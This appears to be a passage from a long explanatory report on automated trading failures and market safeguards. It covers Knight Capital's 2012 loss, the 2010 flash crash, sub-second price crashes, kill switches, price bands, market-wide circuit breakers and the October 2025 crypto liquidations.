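In Kitchen Soap, Allspaw doubts that the rule gives firms much practical help, because words such as "appropriate" and "reasonably designed" are vague and regulators can easily decide after an accident that the controls were neither. Knight presumably thought its design was reasonable, or it would have changed it. A reader replied that the SEC had called for exactly the right safeguard two years earlier, a check at the gateway to the market that limits the damage when the router malfunctions. The vague wording leaves each firm to choose its own threshold, and firms could disagree about whether $2 million or $100 million is appropriate. This matters less in Knight's case, because Knight had no automatic firm-wide threshold.

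### Too fast for people, or too long without a decision

Knight's failure can be read as a case of software acting faster than people could respond. It made about 1,500 trades a second on average, too many for anyone to review. The harm was also practically irreversible. WatersTechnology's *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda* recounts that the regulator refused to reverse the trades, so Knight had to sell what it had bought. Its shares lost 75 per cent of their value in two days, according to Rexrode's *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (2012), and the firm survived only because a group of rivals and fellow brokers invested in exchange for shares.

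David Lauer, who had recently worked as a trader at a high-speed firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that he would have been surprised if the problem had lasted even a minute or two, and that 30 minutes was "shocking". Other traders could excuse Knight's staff for missing the problem for the first minute or so but not after that, particularly since the firm had introduced new software that day and should have been on high alert.

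Whether people could have stopped the program in time depends on how much Knight could afford to lose. No person could have kept the 33 Account within $2 million, since 0.8 seconds is barely enough to react to an expected signal, let alone to interpret a screen and enter a command. But by the estimate above, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $51 million, a ninth of the actual loss, and Knight would probably have survived without a rescue. Staff who noticed the problem at the open had at least several minutes to do this, and could have done it if they had been ready to disconnect SMARS before they understood the fault.

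Stopping a system early also has drawbacks, which critics tend to overlook once they know how an incident ended. Allspaw (2019) contrasts Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which deliberately halted trading for about three hours in July 2015 after a technical fault. He and three colleagues praised the halt as a success in a letter to the *New York Times*. Instead of printing the letter, the newspaper ran an opinion piece that treated the halt as unnecessary for an ordinary glitch. Staff who stop a system in time can seldom show how bad the failure would have been.

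Suppose Knight's staff had thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that a runaway program had created the positions in the 33 Account. If one had, waiting five more minutes would have cost $51 million at the average rate, so the expected cost of waiting was about $5 million. Disconnecting SMARS, which carried roughly 1 per cent of US share trading, for five minutes would very likely have cost less. But the staff did not have these figures at the time, and PMON could not supply them.

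Allspaw is sceptical of written procedures for emergencies because diagnosis depends on experience and improvisation, but a procedure for disconnecting needs much less of either. Knight could have told the technician on duty to cut SMARS off whenever the 33 Account passed a stated sum and nobody could explain why within two minutes. Following that rule would have required a working display and someone to watch it, and Knight would still have lost about $20 million by the estimate above. Only an automatic limit could have kept the loss much smaller. Flanagan (2012) reported that after an SEC roundtable that October, US exchanges began to prepare their own kill switches to cut off a firm that failed to stop itself.

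## The 2010 flash crash and price collapses faster than human reaction

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Knight's loss came from a fault in one firm's software, but most of the programs involved in the flash crash did what their owners had designed them to do. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, spent almost five months reconstructing the afternoon for their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

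The collapse began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that day. Investors who own shares can hedge by selling E-Minis, because if the index falls, the profit on the contracts offsets the loss on the shares.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis |
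| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-Mini falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause trading in the E-Mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-Mini stabilises, but many shares keep falling |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| By 3:08 | The E-Mini and most shares are back near their earlier prices |

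### A selling program that ignored the price

Prices had been falling since the morning on news of the European debt crisis, so part of the Dow's drop of nearly 10 per cent came before the crash. The mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

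The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. According to the CFTC and SEC, the same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts. Its traders had entered some of those earlier orders by hand and used several programs that considered price and time as well as volume.

A volume target is a reasonable rule on most days. When many people are trading, a large sale usually moves the price less, so the seller can sell faster. The rule fails when volume rises without new investors who want to keep what they buy.

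This happened in the E-Mini shortly before the pause. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade often and hold each position only briefly. When they tried to sell the contracts, they found few buyers who would hold them and sold largely to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

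Total volume in those 14 seconds was therefore about 55,000 contracts. Under the 9 per cent rule, the program had to sell about 5,000 more contracts in response to that volume alone, although the fast traders had absorbed only 200.

A simplified example shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, it will sell this many in the next:

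next minute's sales = 0.09 × (10,000 + mS)

| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | settle at about 990 |
| 5 | settle at about 1,640 |
| 10 | settle at 9,000 |
| 12 | grow without limit, by more than 8 per cent a minute |

The sales settle only if m is below 1/0.09, or about 11. In the real market, volume also rose for other reasons, but the program did speed up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, an average of 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes, or 6,700 a minute. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, the economist Albert Kyle thinks the faster selling probably pushed the price down further for a time.

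In principle, someone at the fund company could have cancelled the program during those first 13 minutes. But the program was selling about 9 per cent of trading volume, as instructed, so only the falling price could have warned them. Prices had been falling all day, and the fall became extraordinary only after 2:41, which left about four and a half minutes to understand it and act.

A program that stopped selling whenever the price dropped by, say, 1 per cent in a minute would not have depended on anyone noticing the drop. But the fund company was selling because it feared a fall, and it would have lost part of its hedge just when prices fell fastest.

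### What the exchange's five-second pause did

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, had an automatic safeguard, Stop Logic, against chains of stop-loss orders. Investors place these orders in advance, and each becomes an order to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. In a thin market, one such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next, which pushes it down further.

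Stop Logic checks how far such a chain would move the price. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues report in *The Flash Crash* that the limit for the E-Mini was six index points in either direction, or a little under 0.6 per cent. If the chain would move the price further than that, the exchange pauses trading before executing it. This circuit breaker therefore acts on a forecast, whereas Knight's position limit would have acted on trades already made, had Knight connected it.

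By 2:45:28, waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The selling program still had about 40,000 contracts left to sell. Even at its average pace until then, the program alone would have used up the waiting orders in about 23 seconds if no new buyers had arrived.

During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any. IFM (2011) calls this a "reserve" state. The exchange then held an auction to set a single reopening price, as it does at the start of each day. A sell order that would have executed against the last low bid now had to wait, which gave buyers time to compete for it. The CFTC and SEC found that in those five seconds selling pressure eased somewhat and buying interest grew.

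Five seconds is ample time for a trading program to respond. A trader who was already waiting for a low price could also have entered an order in that time, but one surprised by the collapse could hardly have worked out its cause. The new buying therefore probably came mostly from computers and from people who had decided beforehand to buy.

It is hard to know how much the pause contributed to the recovery. The E-Mini reached its low of the day just as trading stopped, which is good evidence that the pause helped. But the price had also fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters, who might have arrived a few seconds later even without the pause. The CFTC and SEC note in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that Stop Logic had already paused the E-Mini several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008, in similar market conditions.

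### Why many shares kept falling

The E-Mini trades only on CME's electronic platform, so one pause stopped all trading in it. A share can trade on many exchanges and private venues at once. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too fast, but brokers could send their orders elsewhere for immediate execution. Some market participants told the regulators that the slowdown made the fall worse by driving orders to venues with fewer buyers. Others thought it had attracted buyers and softened the fall.

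The exchanges were also partly cut off from one another. US rules normally require an exchange to forward an order to another exchange that offers a better price, but it may stop if the other exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca for this reason. NYSE Arca was the main market for exchange-traded funds, which are investment funds whose shares trade on an exchange.

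These funds made up about 70 per cent of the securities that fell by 60 per cent or more. About 86 per cent of all securities stayed within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, but a few traded for one cent.

The price of one cent a share came from a "stub quote". Market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day, had to quote prices at all times. A firm that did not want to trade could comply by quoting a price so poor that it expected nobody to accept, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Once every better offer had gone, an order to sell at the market price went to the stub quote. Orders to buy reached stub quotes in the same way, and some buyers paid $100,000 for a share.

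Many of the people who sold at such prices were small investors who had placed stop-loss orders days or weeks earlier to protect themselves if prices fell while they were not watching. Most of these orders set a price that would trigger a sale but no minimum sale price.

### Firms stopped by machine and restarted by hand

The buyers who might have prevented these trades had largely left the market. The CFTC and SEC learned from interviews that the sudden fall had triggered circuit breakers in many trading firms' own software at about 2:45. These paused the firms' trading so that traders and risk managers could assess the market before resuming.

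Stopping a trading program puts it in a more or less safe state for the firm, meaning that it does no further harm, because it makes no more bad trades. But if many firms stop at once, they can harm the market, because each one removes its offers to buy. Someone else's order could then trade at one cent even if a firm's circuit breaker worked perfectly.

The trading systems had stopped instantly, but people had to decide when to restart them. They first had to find out whether the prices were real, since a broken data feed could have produced the same numbers. They also checked their losses, their risk limits and whether their computers could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Afterwards, some firms offered to trade fewer shares or at worse prices, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their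 usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

They also worried that the exchanges would cancel trades. A firm that bought a share cheaply would often sell something related at the same time to limit its risk. If the exchange later cancelled only the purchase, the firm would be left with the sale. Possible cancellations may therefore have discouraged some of the buying that could have prevented the bad trades.

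That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all those made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. A sale at a 55 per cent discount was not cancelled. The cancellations reversed much of the worst harm, which the SEC would refuse to do for Knight two years later, but the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary and nobody knew it in advance.

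### The dispute over causes

The regulators made the selling program central to their account. The FIA Principal Traders Group (2010), an association of trading firms, welcomed their report as thorough. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected in a public statement that the fund company's orders were legitimate and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program ran. It added that more than half of the program's contracts sold while the price was rising.

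CME's figures are consistent with the regulators' own, but trading volume is a poor measure of the pressure one seller exerts because it counts the same contract each time it changes hands. The seller's share looks small because the fast traders passed contracts around so quickly. It is better to compare the seller's sales with the number of contracts short-term traders were prepared to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-Mini trade and found that these traders' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The program sold almost six times that many before the pause.

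The data company Nanex objected more specifically that the program never submitted orders that would trade at once at the best available price. If so, the program waited for buyers and is less likely to have driven the price down. But another study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite, by Menkveld and Yueshen, found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which do trade at once.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the fast traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, by selecting the 16 most active of the accounts that had traded heavily but held little over the three days before it. These accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts net on those days or on the day of the crash. The relationship between their trading and price changes was the same during the crash as before it, whereas slower market makers changed their behaviour.

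Kyle concludes that the fast traders' positions were too small either to have caused the crash or to have prevented it. But while they cushioned the fall in the first minutes by buying, they then made it worse by selling, including about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause as the price dropped sharply. A trading pattern that does little damage in a busy market may do much more when almost nobody is left to buy.

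In 2015 US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London, had also contributed to the crash. They charged him with "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash his program had kept large sell orders priced just above the market, and at times these made up more than a fifth of all waiting E-Mini sell orders. Other traders could easily have mistaken them for real selling pressure. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

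His guilty plea established that he broke the law, but not that he caused the crash. The authorities claimed only that he had contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers that helped cause it. He switched the program off at about 2:40, before prices fell fastest. His false orders may still have scared off some buyers earlier in the afternoon, when buyers were already leaving the market.

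These disputed explanations are largely compatible. A large sale met a market with few buyers. Fast traders then resold what they had bought, which raised trading volume, and the seller's volume target made it sell faster. Spoofing may have worsened the shortage of buyers. The relative importance of these factors remains uncertain because nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them.

### Crashes that last less than a second

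The flash crash took minutes, and people at least had time to see it. Much shorter collapses occur in individual shares. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden moves that met three conditions:

- the price fell at least ten times in a row without rising, or rose at least ten times without falling
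- the total change exceeded 0.8 per cent
- the whole move lasted less than 1.5 seconds

Researchers found 18,520 sudden price crashes and spikes (sharp rises), or about 14 per trading day across the market. Spikes were about as common as crashes. In November 2009, one share fell 14 per cent in 25 milliseconds. People need about 130 milliseconds to detect a signal they are waiting for, so the crash was over before anyone could have seen it begin.

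Johnson and colleagues then asked whether the very short events differed in kind from the longer ones. Large price changes over longer periods tend to follow a power law, in which events twice as large are always rarer by the same factor. Events that lasted more than a second fitted this pattern well, but the fit broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and the researchers took the similar timing as a sign that people drop out of the market at such speeds. They concluded that trading passes abruptly from a phase in which people and machines both set prices to an "all-machine phase".

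Their explanation is a model of crowding in which traders each look at the last m price movements, up or down, and choose among strategies for responding to them. There are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. Programs that must act within milliseconds can consider only a short history, so m is small and there are few strategies. Many programs therefore end up following the same one and buy or sell together.

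With 1,000 traders and a history of three movements, there are 16 strategies, or more than 60 traders for each. With a history of ten movements, there are 2,048 strategies, or about two for every trader. By the formulas in the paper, the typical price swing is at least 144 units with the shorter history and about 23 with the longer one. Crowding also makes the swings grow faster as traders join. If the number of traders quadruples and the market stays crowded, the swings also quadruple, whereas without crowding they roughly double.

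The model reproduces the pattern in the data, but Johnson and colleagues built into it much of what it is meant to explain. They assign short histories to machines and a wide range of strategies to people. Their price data do not identify who made each trade, and they acknowledge that other explanations may be possible and that testing them might require that information.

### Fast crashes in thin markets

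Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, propose a simpler cause, a momentary shortage of offers to buy or sell close to the current price (liquidity). Using the same definition, they examined 100 heavily traded US shares in each year and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. They compared their results with an earlier study of 2007 and 2008.

Several of their findings point to thin markets. The gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, which is wide when liquidity is low, began to widen before the events. The largest jumps in quoted prices tended to follow small amounts of trading, as one would expect if few orders were left to absorb a sale. The events were also most common just after the market opened at 9:30 and just after it closed at 4:00, when traders cancel many of their waiting orders.

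On this account, someone cancels orders, which leaves a gap between the prices of those that remain, and the next sale drops the price across that gap. The seller could be a high-frequency trader, a slower program or a person. In 2007 and 2008, a single large order set off 60 per cent of the events. Henrichs and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in all the years they compared, even though machines took over nearly all trading during that time, and they conclude that the mix of people and machines does not matter.

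This weakens the case for an all-machine phase but does not refute it. Johnson and colleagues tied the change to the duration of events, not to a certain year, and programs already did much of the trading in 2007. Henrichs and colleagues also lacked the full list of waiting orders, so they could not directly observe how cancellations led to a crash. They do not rule out other mechanisms.

The definition both teams used has weaknesses. A fixed threshold of 0.8 per cent catches more events whenever prices are volatile, whatever the reason. On 28 January 2021, when a wave of buying forced investors who had bet against certain shares to buy them back, American Airlines alone had 444 events, 30 per cent of the year's total. It would therefore be a mistake to read the rise since 2014 as a steady increase in machine-made crashes. Cheap shares also reach the threshold more easily. Ten one-cent falls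 take more than 6 per cent off a share that costs $1.57, the approximate price in the 14 per cent crash, but only 0.1 per cent off one that costs $100.

Other researchers instead count the most extreme 0.1 per cent of all ten-second price changes. This adjusts for volatility, but it finds extreme events even in a calm year, about two per share on an average trading day. Ten seconds is also long enough for people to trade, so the measure cannot isolate price changes that happen faster than people can react.

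Henrichs and colleagues measured how much of each event's price change later trades reversed. If a share falls from $100 to $99 and then trades at $99.80, it has recovered 80 per cent of the fall. A few shares recovered almost fully with the next trade, but most stayed near the extreme price at first. Within 50 to 100 trades, it was usually clear whether a share would recover almost completely or only in part.

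The loss to any one investor is usually small. Someone who sells 100 shares at $50 and gets a price 0.8 per cent too low loses $40. Investors cannot react in time to save that money once the fall begins, but they could avoid the loss by setting a lowest acceptable price when they place the order. The exchange will not sell below that price. Such a limit on a stop-loss order would have prevented a sale at one cent on 6 May 2010, though the shares might not have sold at all.

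## Automated circuit breakers in financial markets

During the flash crash, the Chicago exchange paused trading in a single futures contract for five seconds. US share markets had a circuit breaker that could halt every share at once if the Dow fell 10 per cent, but prices recovered just before the fall reached that point.

US exchanges had adopted this breaker in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady found that the disorder that month had acted as a circuit breaker, because the market could absorb only so much selling. The exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) quotes the task force's view that planned halts are far better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

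An automatic rule can halt trading within about a second, before falling prices set off more sales. Traders know in advance what will trigger it. The pause gives people minutes to make decisions that take longer. *Critical Market Crashes*, a study of how crashes develop, gives the usual argument that brokers can use the time to contact clients, take new instructions and collect more margin, the deposit that covers possible losses.

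Markets now have several layers of automatic stops:

| Stop | What it measures | Threshold | How long it lasts | Who restarts trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution throttle in a trading firm (EU) | Repeated trades by one strategy | Set by the firm | Until someone switches it back on | A designated employee |
| Price band for one share (US) | Price against its five-minute average | 5 per cent for most large shares, 10 per cent for most others | 15 seconds, then a pause of 5 to 10 minutes | The exchange that lists the share |
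| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 (US) | S&P 500 against the previous close | 7 and 13 per cent | 15 minutes | The listing exchanges |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 (US) | S&P 500 against the previous close | 20 per cent | The rest of the day | The listing exchanges, the next trading day |

### Kill switches inside trading firms

The US market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits, but the European Union explicitly requires a kill switch as well. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel all its unfilled orders on every market it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind each order, which Knight's staff could not do quickly in 2012.

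A kill switch that a person has to operate is only as fast as that person can notice a problem and respond. The regulation therefore also requires alerts within five seconds of a problem and an automatic throttle. After a preset number of repeated executions, the throttle disables the trading system until a designated employee re-enables it.

Knight's faulty program made about 1,500 executions a second on average. A throttle set at 10,000 executions would have stopped it in under seven seconds, with unwanted positions of about $17 million instead of $6.65 billion. A busy but healthy strategy might also reach 10,000 executions, so each firm has to set a limit that suits its normal trading.

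Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so somebody still has to decide what to do with the positions the firm already holds.

### Price bands for single shares

After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers that paused trading in individual stocks during extreme price moves. In April 2011 they proposed replacing these with price bands, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). The new system, called limit up-limit down (LULD), prevents trades outside the band and pauses trading only if the price stays at the band's edge.

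An advisory committee to the regulators supported this change, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Under the new system, a share could return to normal trading without a pause if enough buyers or sellers appeared at the limit price. The bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of May 2010, whether or not a pause followed.

The exchanges' description of the LULD Plan gives the formula:

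price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the past five minutes. The percentage is 5 for shares above $3 in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, an index of large companies, and for some exchange-traded funds. For most other shares above $3 it is 10. The plan's example is a large share at $25, which has a lower band of $23.75 and an upper band of $26.25. With invented times and an invented reopening price, a pause in that share could go as follows:

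| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Heavy selling uses up the offers to buy, and the lowest offer to sell reaches $23.75. Nobody may trade below that price. |
| 10:02:25 | After 15 seconds, some shares offered at $23.75 remain unsold. The listing exchange declares a five-minute pause. |
| 10:02:25 to 10:07:25 | Traders enter and cancel orders while they look for news or check for errors. |
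| 10:07:25 | The exchange holds an auction and the share reopens at $23.00. The new bands are $21.85 and $24.15. |

If buyers had taken all the shares at $23.75 within the 15 seconds, trading would have continued without a pause. If the exchange cannot reopen trading in the share after five minutes, it may extend the pause by another five minutes.

Sometimes the best offer to buy is below the lower band while the best offer to sell is still above it, so the 15-second clock does not start. The listing exchange may then declare a pause if it judges that trading is abnormal.

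Only fast moves trigger price bands, because the reference price follows the market down. During a steady fall, a reference price averaged over five minutes is roughly the share's price two and a half minutes earlier. A share that loses 1 per cent a minute therefore trades about 2.5 per cent below the reference price, well inside a 5 per cent band, and could lose a fifth of its value in 20 minutes without a pause. It would have to fall by nearly 2 per cent a minute to reach the band's lower limit.

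Neither limiting prices nor pausing trading is clearly better. In a computer simulation of traders with stop-loss orders, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found the two about equally effective at preventing falls when both used the same price range and time window. Pausing trading was preferable only when mistaken orders caused the fall and the rule covered individual shares.

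### 24 August 2015: 1,278 pauses in one day

The price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before the US market opened, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 had fallen more than 5 per cent and the E-Mini had fallen to its 5 per cent limit.

US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times on August 24, 2015. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of those pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, an average of more than three each. About 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

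The pauses clustered in these funds because their prices depend on other shares. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than the shares it holds, trading firms buy the fund and sell the shares, which brings the prices back together. But almost half of the shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange had not opened by 9:40, as the fund manager BlackRock noted in *US Equity Market Structure* (2015). Traders could not easily tell what a fund was worth or sell the shares it held to offset a purchase, so few wanted to buy it.

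BlackRock, which sells such funds and so had an interest in blaming the market's rules, also found that 773 of the pauses, about 60 per cent, followed price rises, while 505 followed falls. The pauses after rises often interrupted the recovery of funds that had become far too cheap.

Trading pauses meant to guard against falling prices can also keep a price wrong for longer. Suppose a fund worth $25 reopens at $20. With 5 per cent bands, it cannot trade above $21 before the next pause. If each auction sets the price no higher than the band just reached, the fund goes through four pauses before it returns to $25, which takes about 21 minutes.

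ICI, the US fund industry's trade group, partly blamed the lack of common rules for reopening shares after a pause. Some exchanges later added price limits to their reopening auctions and allowed extra time if an auction could not find a price within them. The MWCB Working Group found that in March 2020, funds reopening under such limits were less likely to pause again within 30 minutes than funds without them. This suggests the limits helped, but the funds were on different exchanges and may have differed in other ways.

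### Market-wide halts in March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close, so it also catches a slow decline that the price bands miss. A central system receives the index value every second. Once the index has fallen 7 per cent, the system alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in more than 9,000 securities. Level 1 and level 2 halts can each occur only once a day, and neither occurs after 3:25 p.m.

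The first level stopped trading four times in March 2020, as fear of Covid-19 spread.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0 per cent | −7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6 per cent | −9.5 per cent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2 per cent | −12 per cent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8 per cent | −5.2 per cent |

The share exchanges halted automatically, but the Chicago futures exchange, CME, halted trading by hand. On each of the four days, its staff were already on a conference call with the other exchanges, expecting a halt. They still took about a minute to stop the affected futures, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the gaps. The staff were alert, had the authority to act, and had a single, well-defined task.

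All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and had apparently calmed the market. It found that second-to-second changes in quoted prices soon settled after reopening to a size typical of other volatile days that spring.

The group consisted of the exchanges that run the halts, with advisers from six trading and investment firms. Its comparison also cannot show what would have happened without a halt. Three of the four halts began just after the opening, when prices usually move most, so prices might have settled anyway.

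*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that trading halts had mixed effects. It used records of individual trades and a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Just after the market reopened, prices were more volatile and the gap between offers to buy and sell was wider, but trading volume rose and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen most. The study concluded that, on balance, the halts helped to stabilise the market.

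The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade group, also reported in a press release on its own research that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Investment Executive noted that the same research found wider gaps between offers to buy and sell after the halts. Wider gaps make trading more expensive, so the calmer market came with higher costs for investors who had to sell immediately.

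March 2020 was a weak test of whether halts can stop a runaway fall. On the first three days when trading halted, the E-Mini had already reached its 5 per cent limit overnight, and shares fell in the morning largely because their prices had not yet adjusted to the news. The index closed below the 7 per cent threshold on all three days. A halt can interrupt panic or mechanical selling, but it should not prevent a lasting fall if investors have good reason to think that companies are worth less.

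*Critical Market Crashes* is more sceptical of circuit breakers, noting that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict ones in 1987 but also some of the largest total losses. It attributes large crashes to losses that build on each other over several days, which a 15-minute halt would do little to prevent.

### The magnet effect and the choice of thresholds

Circuit breakers may also cause some of the selling they are meant to stop. Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped with their shares, which pushes the price towards the threshold. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) calls this the magnet effect and says the evidence on whether price limits work is contested. It cites research finding that institutional investors on the Tehran stock exchange contributed more to the effect than other investors did.

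China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5 per cent threshold, then reached the 7 per cent threshold about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both again, this time hitting 7 per cent within about two minutes of trading resuming, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

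The two thresholds were close together. Once the index had fallen 5 per cent, a further drop of only 2.1 per cent would close the market until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do so as soon as trading resumed. In the United States, the index must fall another 6.5 per cent after the first halt to reach the second, which stops trading for only 15 minutes.

China's breaker was probably one of several reasons for the selling. Investors were also worried about the economy and a weakening currency, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. But the speed of the second fall on both days is hard to explain without the approaching closure.

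US exchanges had made a similar mistake in 1997. They set their thresholds in points of the Dow rather than percentages, so as the index rose, the same point drop became a smaller percentage fall. On 27 October 1997, a drop of 350 points, or 4.5 per cent, halted trading at 2:36. The market reopened at 3:06, fell another 200 points and closed for the day at 3:30. The MWCB Working Group reports that the small gap between the thresholds, and the prospect of an early close, may have added to the selling.

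SEC staff noted that the Dow had fallen at least as much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would justify a halt. In effect, they treated the first halt as a false alarm. The exchanges responded by raising the thresholds for halting trading, then lowered them again after the flash crash.

| In force from | First threshold | Length of first halt | Problem that led to the next change |
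|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points, then about 12 per cent | 1 hour | A rising Dow made 250 points a small fall |
| 1997 | 350 points, then about 5.4 per cent | 30 minutes | Halted trading after a fall of only 4.5 per cent |
| 1998 | 10 per cent | Up to 1 hour | Missed the 9 per cent fall of May 2010 |
| 2012 | 7 per cent | 15 minutes | |

In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee suggested returning the first threshold to 10 per cent, partly because selling in China had intensified near the 7 per cent threshold there. The MWCB Working Group disagreed after March 2020. On 11 March, the S&P 500 fell by 6.07 per cent and then recovered without reaching the first threshold. On 16 March it fell by 12.18 per cent and recovered before reaching the second. A strong magnet effect, in which selling intensifies as prices near a threshold, should have pulled the index down to the next threshold on both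 days.

These two recoveries are evidence against a strong magnet effect, but the four halts add little evidence. On 16 March, the halt came one second after regular trading began, so traders had almost no chance to react to the threshold beforehand. The index fell towards the threshold gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours. The group also drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, which closes the market for the day and therefore gives investors the strongest reason to sell early.

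### Crypto markets in October 2025

Cryptocurrencies trade day and night on many exchanges, and no common rule halts trading on all of them. Many traders borrow heavily to buy crypto futures. When losses have nearly used up a trader's deposit, the exchange's software automatically closes the position, which traders call a liquidation. A trader who has bought futures worth ten times the deposit loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10 per cent. The forced sale can push the price down further and trigger another liquidation, much as one stop-loss order can trigger another.

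On 10 October 2025, US President Donald Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The S&P 500 ended the day down 2.7 per cent, well short of the fall that would trigger the first trading halt. Crypto prices collapsed that evening. The data company CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of liquidated positions in 24 hours, held by some 1.6 million traders. Bitcoin fell by more than 10 per cent at its lowest point, and some smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes.

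As in the flash crash, much of the software did what its designers intended. A liquidation protects the exchange from a trader who cannot pay, but the exchange's software keeps selling even when the whole market is falling. Some exchanges also closed profitable positions to balance their books. Traders who held those positions as hedges lost their protection during the crash.

A 15-minute halt across all exchanges could have interrupted this chain and given traders time to add to their deposits. But it would have been hard to organise because no authority supervises all the exchanges. If only one exchange had stopped, its customers would have been unable to sell while prices kept falling elsewhere. Crypto traders also borrow more heavily than share traders, so it is impossible to tell from the crash how much of the damage came from the lack of a shared circuit breaker.

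### Regulators on trading by AI

At a central banking conference in June 2026, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warned that AI may spread fast trading from shares and currencies into markets with fewer buyers and weaker safeguards. He said in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026) that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private or fragmented markets.

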